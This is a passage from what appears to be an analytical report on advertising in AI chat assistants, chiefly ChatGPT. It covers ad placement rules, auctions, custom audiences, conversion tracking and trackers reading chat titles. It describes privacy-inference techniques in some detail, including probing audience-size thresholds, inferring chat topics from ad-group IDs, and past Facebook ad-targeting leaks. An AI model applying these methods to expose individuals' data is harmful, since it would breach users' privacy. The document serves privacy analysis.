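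Another objection is that search engines have held sensitive queries for decades. The comparison of Indian users' histories supports this for broad personal facts. A series of searches can also reveal a plan. If the payroll manager searched for "electrician course over 40", "boss shouts at me" and "can't sleep work stress", anyone who read the three together could guess much of his story.

They still wouldn't learn that he has $14,000 or that he is waiting for his bonus. People have little reason to type such facts into a search box, because they don't help find a page, but an assistant needs them to give useful advice. This difference is shrinking as search engines become more conversational. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in a chat, has a billion monthly users according to Mobile Dev Memo, and Google can add what those users write to the search histories it already has.

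## How AI assistants choose and place ads

Suppose the woman who wants a pram asks ChatGPT to help her choose one. She writes that her baby is due in June, she has $600 to spend and she lives up four flights of stairs. ChatGPT suggests three light prams, and an ad for a fourth appears under its reply. OpenAI's help pages and policies explain much of what happens between her message and that ad.

### Which chats can carry an ad

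She will see ads only if she uses ChatGPT's Free plan or Go, a low-cost subscription. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans have no ads, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page updated on 22 October 2026. Temporary Chats, which don't use or add to memory, have no ads either. People who haven't logged in may see ads, but only ones suitable for all ages.

OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. Because children can lie about their age, software also estimates users' ages from signs such as how old the account is, what time of day they use it and what topics they discuss. Protecting children from ads therefore involves analysing how adults use ChatGPT too.

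OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026, version of 20 November) also keep ads out of chats about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. The same applies to chats that reveal significant mental distress, grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The policies also exclude political campaigning, gambling and weapons, partly because advertisers don't want to appear beside these topics.

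A chat that mentions a sensitive subject in passing can still be eligible for ads. OpenAI's software checks whether the subject is central to the chat and whether the user has disclosed a difficult personal situation. The pram chat could probably carry an ad even though it mentions a pregnancy, but it shouldn't carry one if the woman wrote that she was bleeding and afraid of losing the baby.

The payroll manager who wants to resign is a harder case. His request for a letter is harmless, but by the tenth message he has mentioned a boss who shouts at him and nights with four hours' sleep. The software has to classify whether this is "significant" distress, and the policy gives no error rate. The software that Mollaeefar and colleagues used on shared chats often missed private details. OpenAI's software has a different task and may perform much better, but it also has to find sensitive facts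 in ordinary sentences.

The placement rules determine which chats can carry an ad, but they don't prevent a sensitive chat from influencing an ad elsewhere. If the payroll manager discusses his insomnia in February, no ad should appear in that chat. If he asks about laptops in March with personalisation on, the ad system may use his past chats, and the placement rules don't exclude the one about insomnia.

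A second set of rules covers what advertisers can promote. OpenAI bans ads for dating apps, alcohol, gambling and political causes. It also bans ads for individual jobs and homes, the kind of ad that Ali and colleagues found Facebook showed to skewed audiences. Job and property sites can still advertise if their ads and landing pages don't refer to particular listings. Software reviews each advertiser, ad and landing page, and passes some decisions to human reviewers.

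Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to these rules between March and mid-August. Approved US advertisers can now promote credit cards, personal loans, health insurance and medical tests, but ads for debt settlement and credit repair are still banned. A lender could therefore show an ad to the payroll manager while he plans his course in electrical work, unless the software classifies him as being in serious financial trouble.

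### How the system finds an ad that fits

Before the woman writes anything, the pram maker has uploaded its ads and context hints, which describe conversations where its product may be relevant. One hint might read "parents choosing a pram for a small flat". According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, these hints help the system match ads to chats but don't work like the exact keywords that advertisers buy on search engines. The pram maker can also choose which places to advertise in, or upload a list of customers as a custom audience.

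EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) has the fullest description of the next steps. Software turns the context of the chat into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An ad for a pram that is "light enough to carry upstairs" can therefore match a message about four flights of stairs, even though the two share few words. A fast, approximate search then picks possible matches from the ads on file.

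A language model interprets the chat and suggests candidate ads. It can consider several messages together, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). For example, it can combine a user's mention of stairs in her first message with the budget she gives in her fourth. Other software checks each ad's eligibility and relevance, applies the advertiser's targeting and budget, and removes duplicates. An auction then sets the winner and the price. Finally, the system can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

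This targeting is partly contextual and partly behavioural. The system always uses the current chat, along with the woman's general location and language. If she has personalisation on, it may also use her past chats, her saved memories and the ads she has clicked or hidden. It might then favour an ad for a narrow pram because she asked last month how to fit a cot into a small bedroom.

Ads can fit a chat closely because advertisers write many versions of them. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026) advises giving each title and description a different angle. The pram maker might write one ad about weight, another about price and a third about fitting into a car boot. The woman sees the one about weight, and the pram maker doesn't learn about her stairs.

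The advertiser's text appears below ChatGPT's reply, but a separate OpenAI model writes what EconoTimes describes as a neutral introduction for each ad. OpenAI does this even though it bans ads that imitate ChatGPT's voice. The company's promise that ads don't influence answers doesn't cover the introduction, because that text is part of the ad.

By default, the model that answers the woman doesn't receive the ad. To ask about it, she can select "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu, which shares the ad with the model. ChatGPT may refer back to that conversation in later chats if she lets it use her chat history. Just viewing, clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memories about her.

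OpenAI matches ads to conversations itself, rather than sending a description of the user to dozens of bidders, as happens in real-time bidding. Asad Awan, who runs OpenAI's ad business, said in an interview, *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, that the company has to do the matching because it doesn't share the conversation with advertisers. It still does so now that more companies have begun selling the ad space. In November 2026 OpenAI signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, two firms from the older auction business, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers use the two firms' software to set budgets, upload ads and place bids, but OpenAI's system still controls the ads.

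### How the auction sets a price

OpenAI describes its auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" but publishes no formula. In the standard form of such an auction, each ad gets a score:

**score = bid × relevance**

The highest score wins. The winner then pays just enough per click to match the score of the runner-up:

**price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance**

Suppose two pram makers, A and B, compete for the ad space under the woman's chat. A's pram is heavy, so its ad is less relevant to someone who has to climb four flights of stairs.

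| | Bid per click | Relevance | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Loses |
| B | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | Wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 |

B wins although it bid less. It would still pay $2.50 if it had bid $10, so it has little reason to bid below what a click is worth to it. With a more relevant ad, scored at 1.0, B would pay only $2, which gives advertisers a reason to write ads that suit particular chats.

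Now suppose the woman has already bought one of A's cots, and A doubles its bid to $8 for people who have. Its score rises to 4.0 against B's 2.4, so A wins and pays 2.4 ÷ 0.5 = $4.80. The woman sees the heavier pram even though her chat hasn't changed.

OpenAI would earn more from this result too. Suppose relevance reflects how often people click, so that 1,000 views bring eight clicks for B and five for A. B's ad earns OpenAI 8 × $2.50, or $20. If the highest bidder had simply won and paid the second-highest bid, A's ad would have earned 5 × $3, or $15. Weighting by relevance helps both OpenAI and the user in this case. But if A doubles its bid, its less relevant ad wins and earns OpenAI 5 × $4.80, or $24. The weighting makes advertisers pay more to show people a poorly matched ad, but doesn't stop them from doing so.

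These bids are realistic, since OpenAI suggests that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. The relevance scores are invented, and OpenAI's system may weigh other factors. It selects ads for "expected relevance and outcomes", and an outcome can be a purchase. An ad may therefore score well because people like the woman tend to buy the product, even if another product would suit her better.

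When OpenAI launched its ad test in February 2026, it told users that if several advertisers matched a chat, the most relevant would appear first. It didn't mention bids. By October, its help page mentioned both relevance and bids.

### What users can switch off

ChatGPT has separate settings for personalising ads and for removing them. If a user turns off personalisation, they still see ads, but the system chooses them using the current chat and basic context such as general location. A narrower setting stops the system from using past chats and memory to choose ads. Users can also see which topics OpenAI has linked to them for advertising, hide or report an ad, and find out why they are seeing it.

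A ChatGPT user can delete their ads data. OpenAI then stops using it for ads and removes it from its servers within 30 days. This clears the user's history of ads and topics but not their chats, which the system can still use to choose new ads if personalisation and memory stay on. A user who wants a lasting change therefore also needs to turn off personalisation.

Free ChatGPT users can also remove ads without paying. Under "Ads controls" in the settings, they can choose "Change plan to go ad-free" and then "Reduce message limits". They then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation and deep research, a feature for longer investigations. Go subscribers who want to remove ads have to either return to the Free plan and use this option or upgrade to Plus or Pro. OpenAI says the option may vary by region. It suits someone who asks a few questions a week much better than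 a student who uses ChatGPT all day.

### Why European users get different ads

Press reports have disagreed about whether OpenAI uses past chats to choose ads, often because they were describing different settings or countries. According to the October help page, OpenAI may use past chats and memory if personalisation is on, but personalised ads "are not initially available" in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

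Before ads arrived in August, OpenAI told European users by email that "ads will not be personalised" to begin with, according to PPC Land. A woman in Berlin who asks about prams can still get a pram ad based on that chat, her general location and her type of device. If she lived in Boston and had personalisation on, the ad might instead be based on what she wrote last month.

OpenAI's European privacy policy describes two kinds of ads for Free and Go users, according to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026). Personalised ads, which OpenAI plans to introduce, can draw on earlier chats and will require the user's consent. Generic ads use the current chat, location, time of day and device type. OpenAI shows these on the basis of "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent under the law. Reports that past chats play no part in ads were therefore right only about generic ads.

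European users will therefore have to opt in to personalisation, whereas users elsewhere can turn it off, according to the help page. Consent under EU law requires a clear action, and people can withdraw it later, as Digiday points out. The difference could matter a great deal because many people never change a default.

OpenAI's European launch also shows that an assistant can carry ads without using past chats, but not how much money the company gives up by doing so. If generic ads earn nearly as much as personalised ones, the case for using people's chat histories is weak. Outsiders can't tell whether they do unless OpenAI publishes revenue for both kinds.

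### From an American test to 89 countries

OpenAI first sold ChatGPT ads to a small group of advertisers, who paid for views. It later added the option to pay per click and let businesses sign up for themselves (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). The company then expanded quickly into other countries, including 31 in Europe (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
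|---|---|
| 9 February | Tests begin in the United States |
| 26 March | OpenAI announces tests in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| 5 May | US businesses begin buying ads directly and paying by the click |
| 11 August | OpenAI announces that ads have launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| Late August | Ads expand to 31 European countries |
| 31 August | OpenAI reports ads in more than 40 countries and revenue at a pace of $1 billion a year |
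| October | Ads reach 89 countries |

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent that a business has paid for. The woman could ask a pram maker's agent whether the wheels come off, for example. OpenAI promises on its help page that advertisers see only the messages users send them through an ad. But to get a useful answer, she might tell the agent much of what she had told ChatGPT.

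In October OpenAI introduced ads with several pictures, which appear while ChatGPT generates an image, according to the company's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). It has also tested showing ads from several advertisers in one space, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's target for ad revenue is much higher than what it has earned so far. The company aimed to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). In August, it announced that ads were bringing in revenue at a pace of $1 billion a year. Even at that pace from the first day, ads would have earned less than $600 million by the end of August. To meet its 2026 target, OpenAI would have to earn the other $1.9 billion in four months, at almost six times the August pace.

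### What other companies do

Companies differ in whether ads appear beside a chat and in whether a chat affects ads elsewhere. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared the official positions of several companies in May 2026. The table's entries for Microsoft, Google and Anthropic come from that comparison. The other entries come from company announcements, except for the information on Perplexity's retreat from ads, which comes from press reports.

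| Company | Position on ads | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Labelled ads below ChatGPT's replies on the Free and Go plans | November 2026 |
| Meta | Uses chats with Meta AI to choose ads on its other services | December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Paid ads in Copilot, separate from the reply | May 2026 |
| Google | Paid ads in its AI search results | May 2026 |
| Amazon | Ads in Rufus, its shopping assistant | 2024 |
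| xAI | Elon Musk told advertisers of plans for ads in Grok's answers | August 2025 |
| Perplexity | Began testing sponsored follow-up questions in 2024, then began phasing out ads | Early 2026 |
| Anthropic | No ads in Claude | May 2026 |

Meta's approach is the hardest for users to notice. The connection is obvious if the woman asks ChatGPT about prams and sees a pram ad below the reply, but if she asks Meta AI, the ad may appear on Instagram days later, among ads that Meta chose because of her clicks, her friends or a shop's tracking pixel. Meta has said it doesn't use chats about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to show ads. This promise goes further than OpenAI's placement rules in one respect, because it limits which chats Meta can learn from as well as where ads appear.

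Google and Microsoft sold search ads before they built AI assistants. Their advertisers can reach people who ask an AI a question in much the same way as they reach people who type a search query. Ads in AI search are therefore a smaller change than ads in ChatGPT, which people had used for more than three years without ads.

Amazon is both a competitor and a partner of OpenAI. Since September 2026, companies that advertise through Amazon have also been able to buy ads in ChatGPT, according to *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026). For example, a pram maker that sells mainly on Amazon can now reach shoppers in ChatGPT without a separate business relationship with OpenAI.

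Anthropic has made the broadest commitment against advertising. It has said that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, that advertisers won't influence replies, and that Claude won't promote other companies' products unless users ask. Anthropic promoted this position in a Super Bowl ad that criticised advertising in AI, just before OpenAI started its ad tests. It has a commercial interest in drawing this contrast because it sells subscriptions and business access.

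A promise to stay free of ads can also change. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort (Localogy, *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI began testing them less than two years later. Altman had stated a preference, not a commitment like Anthropic's, but the episode shows how quickly a company's need for money can change its view of ads.

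### Should ads pay for free assistants?

OpenAI argues that ads let more people use better AI. Every reply costs money, and most ChatGPT users are on the free plan. Image generation and personalisation are especially expensive, and without ads OpenAI might have to limit them to people who can afford a subscription. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, has said that "ads get a bad rap" and that people ultimately enjoy the services ads pay for, according to MediaPost.

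This is a serious argument, because an assistant that explains a tenancy agreement or helps with schoolwork may be worth most to people with little money. But the same people give up privacy for it, since Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads. The free option without ads eases this trade-off, but it gives poorer users a less capable service. At August's pace, ad revenue per user was also too low to show that ads could fund much free access.

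Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the tests began. In a February 2026 essay for *The New York Times*, she wrote that she didn't consider all advertising wrong. Her first concern was the record of what users had already told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them. She warned that ads built on this record could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

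Hitzig's other concern was that a growing ad business would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules. She expected the first ads to follow the company's principles but feared that later ones wouldn't. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly predicts pressure to put ads inside ChatGPT's answers, because advertisers are unlikely to be satisfied with a labelled box when the chatbot's appeal lies in its personal replies.

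The first ten months give this prediction some support. OpenAI added bids to its explanation of how it ranks ads, began accepting lenders and health companies as advertisers, and moved from selling views to selling clicks and then purchases. It also began testing agents that speak for advertisers. On its site for advertisers, OpenAI promotes "richer context signals" from what people share in ChatGPT, the same material that worries Hitzig.

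Yet none of these changes broke OpenAI's central promises of February. In November it still banned political ads, kept ads out of the most sensitive chats and gave users a way to avoid ads. Its October help page still promised to label ads, keep them out of answers and never sell users' data. Any new ad business would also make many of these changes as it grew. And a company that planned to drop its principles would hardly need to begin in Europe without personalised ads.

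Anyone can see whether an ad is labelled, but the NYU centre, citing the writer Alberto Romano, objects that users can't tell whether OpenAI has adjusted a model to favour a product. OpenAI says its ad system runs on separate models and code. This would prevent an advertiser's bid from directly changing a reply, but it wouldn't stop the company from training the answering model to favour a product. Researchers could look for such a change by asking the same questions on accounts with and without ads, though the plans also use different models, which would complicate the comparison.

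OpenAI says it has seen no effect from ads on its measures of trust and that few people dismiss them. It published no figures to support this, and people may trust ChatGPT as much as before because they don't know how it uses their chats. The company also says it doesn't try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, wants to judge ads by whether they help people get things done, according to AdExchanger. If OpenAI keeps to these aims, it will avoid one of the incentives that shaped social media, but it will still earn more when people click and buy.

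The 2030 target gives some idea of how strong the incentive could become. To earn $100 billion from the 1.2 billion weekly users ChatGPT had in October, OpenAI would need about $83 a year from each, more than twice what Facebook was earning per user in early 2022. Even with twice as many users, it would need about $42 from each, slightly more than Facebook earned. OpenAI may miss the target or lower it. To reach it, the company would have to show many more ads, charge much more for each one or sell new kinds of advertising.

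## What advertisers can learn without reading a conversation

OpenAI promises to give advertisers only totals, never users' chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses. But an advertiser can supply its own list of people and see who arrives on its website after clicking an ad.

### Advertising to a list of people

The pram maker can create a custom audience in ChatGPT by uploading the email addresses of people who bought its cots. OpenAI accepts email addresses, phone numbers, hashed versions of either, and the advertising IDs of Android phones, according to its *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. It matches the entries to its own users, usually within half an hour, and normally deletes the file within a day. The audience remains, and the pram maker can add or remove people later, but it doesn't learn which entries matched.

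If at least 25,000 users match, the pram maker can show its ad only to people on the list. It can also multiply its bid for them by 0.1 to 10. With fewer matches, it can only exclude them, for example to avoid advertising prams to people who have just bought one. Exclusion still requires an upload, so a shop can end up sending OpenAI a customer's email address to avoid showing her an ad. OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid custom audiences in campaigns for the European Economic Area and Switzerland while personalised ads are unavailable there.

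Reporting for 404 Media in October 2026, the journalist Joseph Cox tested ChatGPT's ad system. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) describes two ads that told users ChatGPT wasn't private and that OpenAI hired people to read chats. He asked the system to place them in conversations about privacy, AI and current technology. In a newsletter, *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, he explained that he did not upload anyone's personal data, so the test showed that an outsider can easily advertise by topic but did not try list matching on real people. Cox acknowledged that this kind of targeting is fairly standard in advertising, but he was concerned that most ChatGPT users probably don't know about it.

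OpenAI replied that being on a list "does not, by itself, cause an ad to be shown". It added that advertisers can't see who matched or pick out individuals, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). Cox also asked whether OpenAI hashes the raw addresses that advertisers upload, as Meta does, but got no answer. Cox gave the minimum list size as 25,000 entries, but OpenAI counts only matched users, so a list usually has to be longer than that.

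### The ban on brokers' lists

A company with no customers of its own could buy addresses from a data broker. If half of the addresses matched ChatGPT users, 50,000 records would be enough to target them. At about 20 cents each, as in the Duke study, those records would cost $10,000.

OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) require advertisers to guarantee that their lists are "not purchased, licensed, received, or otherwise obtained from data brokers, data marketplaces" or other outside suppliers. Advertisers may hire an identity resolution company to format or match a list, provided the company adds no outside data. The terms also ban data about sensitive subjects such as health, religion, financial distress and immigration status.

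The ban would be hard to enforce, because a file of email addresses doesn't show where they came from. The terms let OpenAI reject or remove a list, but they rely on the advertiser's word about its source and describe no way of checking it. Deleting the file within a day protects the people listed in it, but also leaves OpenAI with less to examine if somebody complains later.

OpenAI could ask advertisers to show how they collected their email addresses, especially when a new firm uploads 100,000 of them. It could also set traps, as mid-century list owners did when they added dummy names to catch cheats. OpenAI could open ChatGPT accounts with new email addresses and enter those addresses only in competitions that pass entrants' details to brokers. If one of the addresses appeared in a pram maker's upload, the list would very probably have come from a broker. OpenAI may already do something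 like this without disclosing it, since a company has good reason to keep such traps secret.

The terms don't clearly settle whether a shop may use a broker's file to work out which of its own customers are rich, then upload only their addresses. Every address would come from the shop's records, but the shop would have used the broker's data to choose them.

### What a click reveals

When someone clicks an ad in ChatGPT, their browser connects to the advertiser's site, so the site receives their IP address even though OpenAI didn't send it. The link can also include the ID numbers of the campaign, the ad group and the ad, according to OpenAI's *Measure Results*. OpenAI's *Launch Campaigns* describes an ad group as a set of ads organised around a theme or intent, with its own context hints. An advertiser can therefore use the ad group's ID number to infer what kind of conversation a visitor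 probably had.

Suppose a college that trains electricians sets up two ad groups. The context hint for one is "people changing career after 40", and the hint for the other is "people leaving a job because of a bad manager". Both contain the same ad, "Train as an electrician in a year". A user sees only the ad, but if he clicks it, the college can tell from the number in the link which group the ad came from.

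Context hints aren't exact, so the ad will also reach people who never discussed the topic. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 0.5% of users have discussed leaving a job because of a bad manager. The ad reaches 40% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, and one in 100 people who see it clicks. Among a million users, this gives:

| | Discussed the topic | Did not discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 995,000 |
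| See the ad | 2,000 | 995 |
| Click | 20 | About 10 |

The chance that a visitor from this ad discussed the topic is:

**(0.005 × 0.40) ÷ (0.005 × 0.40 + 0.995 × 0.001) ≈ 67%**

Before the click, the college's best guess would have been 0.5%, the share among all users. The click rate doesn't matter if both groups click equally often. If people with bad managers clicked three times as often as the rest, the chance would rise to 86%. If both groups clicked equally often but the ad reached 1% of everyone else instead of 0.1%, the chance would fall to 17%. The college doesn't know these rates, so it can't be sure how much it can infer from a click.

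The click doesn't give the college the payroll manager's name, but he supplies it himself if he orders a prospectus, buys something or logs in. Some companies already sell tools that can help link the click to a name. CallRail's *ChatGPT Ads* describes how its software ties phone calls and completed forms to the campaign, ad group and ad that led to them. AnyTrack can pass the campaign labels from a ChatGPT click to an advertiser's other ad platforms and use them to build custom audiences, according to its *ChatGPT Ads UTM Parameters*. Information about what someone probably discussed with ChatGPT could then influence the ads they see elsewhere.

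OpenAI's contract forbids much of this. Advertisers may not use data from its ad services to identify a user, to infer "sensitive or other information" about anyone, or to build segments of OpenAI's users. Read literally, this would ban even the college's guess about the payroll manager's boss. But the college can make that guess on its own computers, where OpenAI is unlikely to notice. Removing ad-group numbers from links wouldn't stop the college either, because it could send each group to a slightly different page.

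Search ads have allowed similar inferences for years. Every major search and social platform had offered such labels for a decade before ChatGPT added them in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT advertisers face 10 days to opt out of automatic advanced matching*. A click on a search ad can be stronger evidence, since the advertiser can choose the exact words that trigger the ad, but a context hint can describe a whole situation. OpenAI bars ads from many of the most sensitive chats, which limits what advertisers can learn this way as long as its software detects those chats.

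### Purchase data sent to OpenAI

Advertisers also send information to OpenAI through its conversion tools, which measure whether ads lead to sales. When the woman who wants a pram clicks an ad, OpenAI adds a code called `oppref` to the link. If the pram shop has installed OpenAI's tracking pixel, the pixel stores the code in a cookie. If she then buys something, the pixel sends OpenAI the code and details of the purchase, as OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* and its technical guides describe. OpenAI can then credit the sale to the ad.

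The shop can also report sales from its own servers. These reports can include a hashed email address, a postcode and an unhashed IP address, according to OpenAI's *Conversions API*. They can cover purchases made by phone or in a physical shop.

If the code is missing, OpenAI can use contact details to match a purchase to an ad. A feature called automatic advanced matching finds these details in forms and elsewhere on the shop's site and hashes them before sending them to OpenAI. The woman may have typed her email address only to get a receipt.

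In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, the pseudonymous researcher Buchodi (2026) examined this traffic on an Android phone and reported that ChatGPT set a cookie linked to the user's account. The phone's browser then sent that cookie to OpenAI from 12 commercial sites, including Wayfair and Coursera. In a larger sample of traffic, 638 of the 881 pixels whose setting was known used automatic matching. Some of the addresses sent to OpenAI were for pages about a medical condition or help with debt.

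Buchodi also found that OpenAI classed this cookie as an analytics cookie, so people who refused marketing cookies but accepted analytics could still receive it. OpenAI's support team acknowledged questions about this but didn't answer them.

The title of Buchodi's post overstates the evidence. The test showed that OpenAI received data it could link to a ChatGPT account, but nobody outside OpenAI observed the final match on its servers, as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) notes. Only about one in five ChatGPT sessions produced the token needed to set the cookie. The method doesn't work in iPhone browsers, and Buchodi didn't test it on desktop Chrome.

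OpenAI doesn't currently use data from the pixel to personalise ads for individual users, according to its *Measurement Pixel*. But its *Conversion Terms* (2026) allow it to use conversion data to build custom audiences for the advertiser and to improve its own products.

According to OpenAI's data processing addendum (2026), OpenAI is an independent controller of most of this data, which means it decides how to use the data, within the law and its terms, instead of only following the advertiser's instructions. It acts on the advertiser's behalf when it matches uploaded lists and when it processes data that advertisers mark as coming from people who opted out in certain places. OpenAI also says it would respect opt-outs if it began using pixel data for personalisation.

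### How Facebook's ad tools revealed private facts

Advertisers have learned private facts from the totals in ad reports before. In *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads* (2010), Aleksandra Korolova aimed Facebook ads at a single person by combining known details, such as the person's employer, school and town. She then ran copies of the ad for different possible values of a private detail, such as age. Only the copy with the correct age got any views, so Facebook's report showed her the person's age.

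Facebook responded by blocking campaigns that would reach fewer than about 20 people. Korolova pointed out that an attacker could get around this by creating fake accounts with the same details as the target.

Eight years later, *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting* (Venkatadri et al., 2018) described another leak, which an attacker could exploit without running any ads. Facebook showed advertisers a rounded estimate of each custom audience's size. The researchers adjusted an audience until adding one more person would push the estimate up to the next round number.

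Researchers used Facebook's estimates of audience size to find the phone number behind an email address. They put many possible phone numbers into an audience, then added the email address. If the person's number was already there, the estimate didn't rise, because Facebook counted each person only once. By repeating this with different sets of numbers, they could work out the full phone number. Facebook acknowledged the flaw and adopted a variant of the researchers' fix, which was to change how it handled duplicate entries.

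OpenAI's minimum audience of 25,000 is much higher than Facebook's early limit. The minimum applies after exclusions, so an advertiser also can't include 30,000 people and then exclude all but one. But the minimum could still reveal that someone uses ChatGPT. Ads Manager, OpenAI's tool for advertisers, marks smaller audiences "Exclusion only". An advertiser could reduce its list to one match below the minimum, add a single email address and see whether the label disappeared. If it did, the address would belong to a ChatGPT user.

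The test would reveal only that the person has an account, and it would fail if OpenAI varied the threshold slightly. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention such a safeguard. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Set up custom audiences for your campaign*, advertisers in July 2026 couldn't edit a list after creating it. This would have made the test slower.

### How to hide one person in a total

A minimum group size doesn't protect someone if an advertiser can find out what everyone else in the group did. Suppose a report shows 20 clicks from a large audience, and the advertiser already knows whether each person except one clicked. If it can account for 19 of the clicks, the twentieth came from the remaining person. An advertiser can also learn whether someone clicked by comparing the totals for two large groups that differ only by that person, if everyone else behaves the same way both times.

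Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to a report, so that its contents depend very little on any one person. A method M is differentially private if it satisfies this rule:

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]**

Here D and D′ are any two sets of records that differ by one person, and S is any set of possible reports. The formula limits how much more likely including that person's record can make a report. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε gives more privacy.

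Suppose the true number of clicks is 20 if the payroll manager clicked and 19 if he didn't. With epsilon set to 0.5, the system can add noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. The noise moves the total up or down by two clicks on average.

If the report shows 21 clicks, the noise was +1 if he clicked and +2 if he didn't. Noise of +1 is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as noise of +2. If the college had thought there was a 50% chance that he clicked, the report would raise it only to 62%. Without noise, a college that already knew about the other 19 would know for certain whether he clicked.

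Noise of this size hardly matters to an advertiser with 2,000 clicks, but it makes a report of five clicks much less useful. The protection weakens if the system reports the same total repeatedly with fresh noise each time, because the advertiser can average the reports. Ten such reports would raise the limit from 1.65 to as much as e^5, or about 148. A system therefore has to limit how much it reveals about each person across all its reports.

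Differential privacy protects individuals but still lets advertisers learn about groups. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a science-fiction book club whose members have an unusually high rate of cancer. The noise added to protect individuals would leave that finding largely intact, and the advertiser might know exactly who belonged to the club. Custom audiences raise the same problem because they consist of people the advertiser can already name.

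For example, an employer with 40,000 staff could upload their contact details and advertise career coaching to them, using a hint about people who want to resign. If the ad got a lot of views, that might suggest that many staff were thinking of leaving. This would be poor evidence because the hint is inexact, and OpenAI's terms would forbid the employer from using it to infer anything about a particular worker.

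Hogan and colleagues prove that any useful advertising system must reveal some new information about its audience. This leak may be harmless, for example if a pram maker learns only that people who live upstairs prefer light prams. The researchers argue that systems should account for how sensitive the information is as well as how much of it leaks.

Another approach is to choose ads on the user's device. The phone or browser receives several possible ads and picks one using data that stays on the device, so the ad company doesn't need a copy of the person's profile. Google's FLEDGE proposal moved part of the choice into the browser. Choosing ads on the device would protect ChatGPT users' privacy less, because OpenAI's servers already process their chats.

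Neither adding noise nor choosing ads on the device protects someone who clicks. The payroll manager would still arrive at the college's website with the ad group's number in the link. On Meta's services, a click probably reveals less about what someone told the assistant, because Meta combines chats with many other signals when it chooses ads.

OpenAI documents only one of these protections, a minimum group size, and only for targeting or adjusting bids with custom audiences. Its guide to ad reports mentions neither added noise nor a minimum number of people. The reports can separate results by ad, device, country and platform, and view and click counts update about every 15 minutes. OpenAI estimates some conversions from patterns in other data to fill gaps in measurement, not to hide what individual users did.

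## How conversations reach trackers, brokers and buyers

An assistant can pass on parts of a conversation even if it shows no ads. Assistants' websites and phone apps often contain code from other companies that counts visitors, records errors or measures the assistant's own advertising. This code can collect information about what users are discussing. Browser extensions can copy whole conversations, and a bankrupt company can sell the conversations it has stored.

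### How a chat title becomes tracking data

Suppose the payroll manager asks an assistant for help with his resignation letter and mentions that his boss shouts at him. The assistant names the chat "Resigning over a hostile manager" so that he can find it later. Many assistants also use this name as the page's title, the text a browser shows on its tab. If the page contains a tracking pixel, the pixel reads the title and sends it to another company, as it would on any other website.

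The table compares what the same pixel might collect on a shop's site and on an assistant's site, using invented values.

| What the pixel sends | Shop | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Page title | Men's work boots | Resigning over a hostile manager |
| Page address | shop.example/boots | assistant.example/chat/91c4 |
| Cookie ID | 5f21… | 5f21… |

Because the cookie ID is the same on both sites, the company that runs the pixel can tell that the person who looked at boots also wants to resign.

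For *Penny for Your Prompts* (2027), Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026. On nine of them, they used a modified browser to log which script read which part of the page. All nine sent chat titles to other companies when a user returned to an earlier chat, because the sites treated each chat as a separate page and the trackers recorded a new page view. Six also sent the title or the prompt when the user submitted the prompt. On Writesonic, a writing assistant, even deleting a chat sent its title to Google Analytics.

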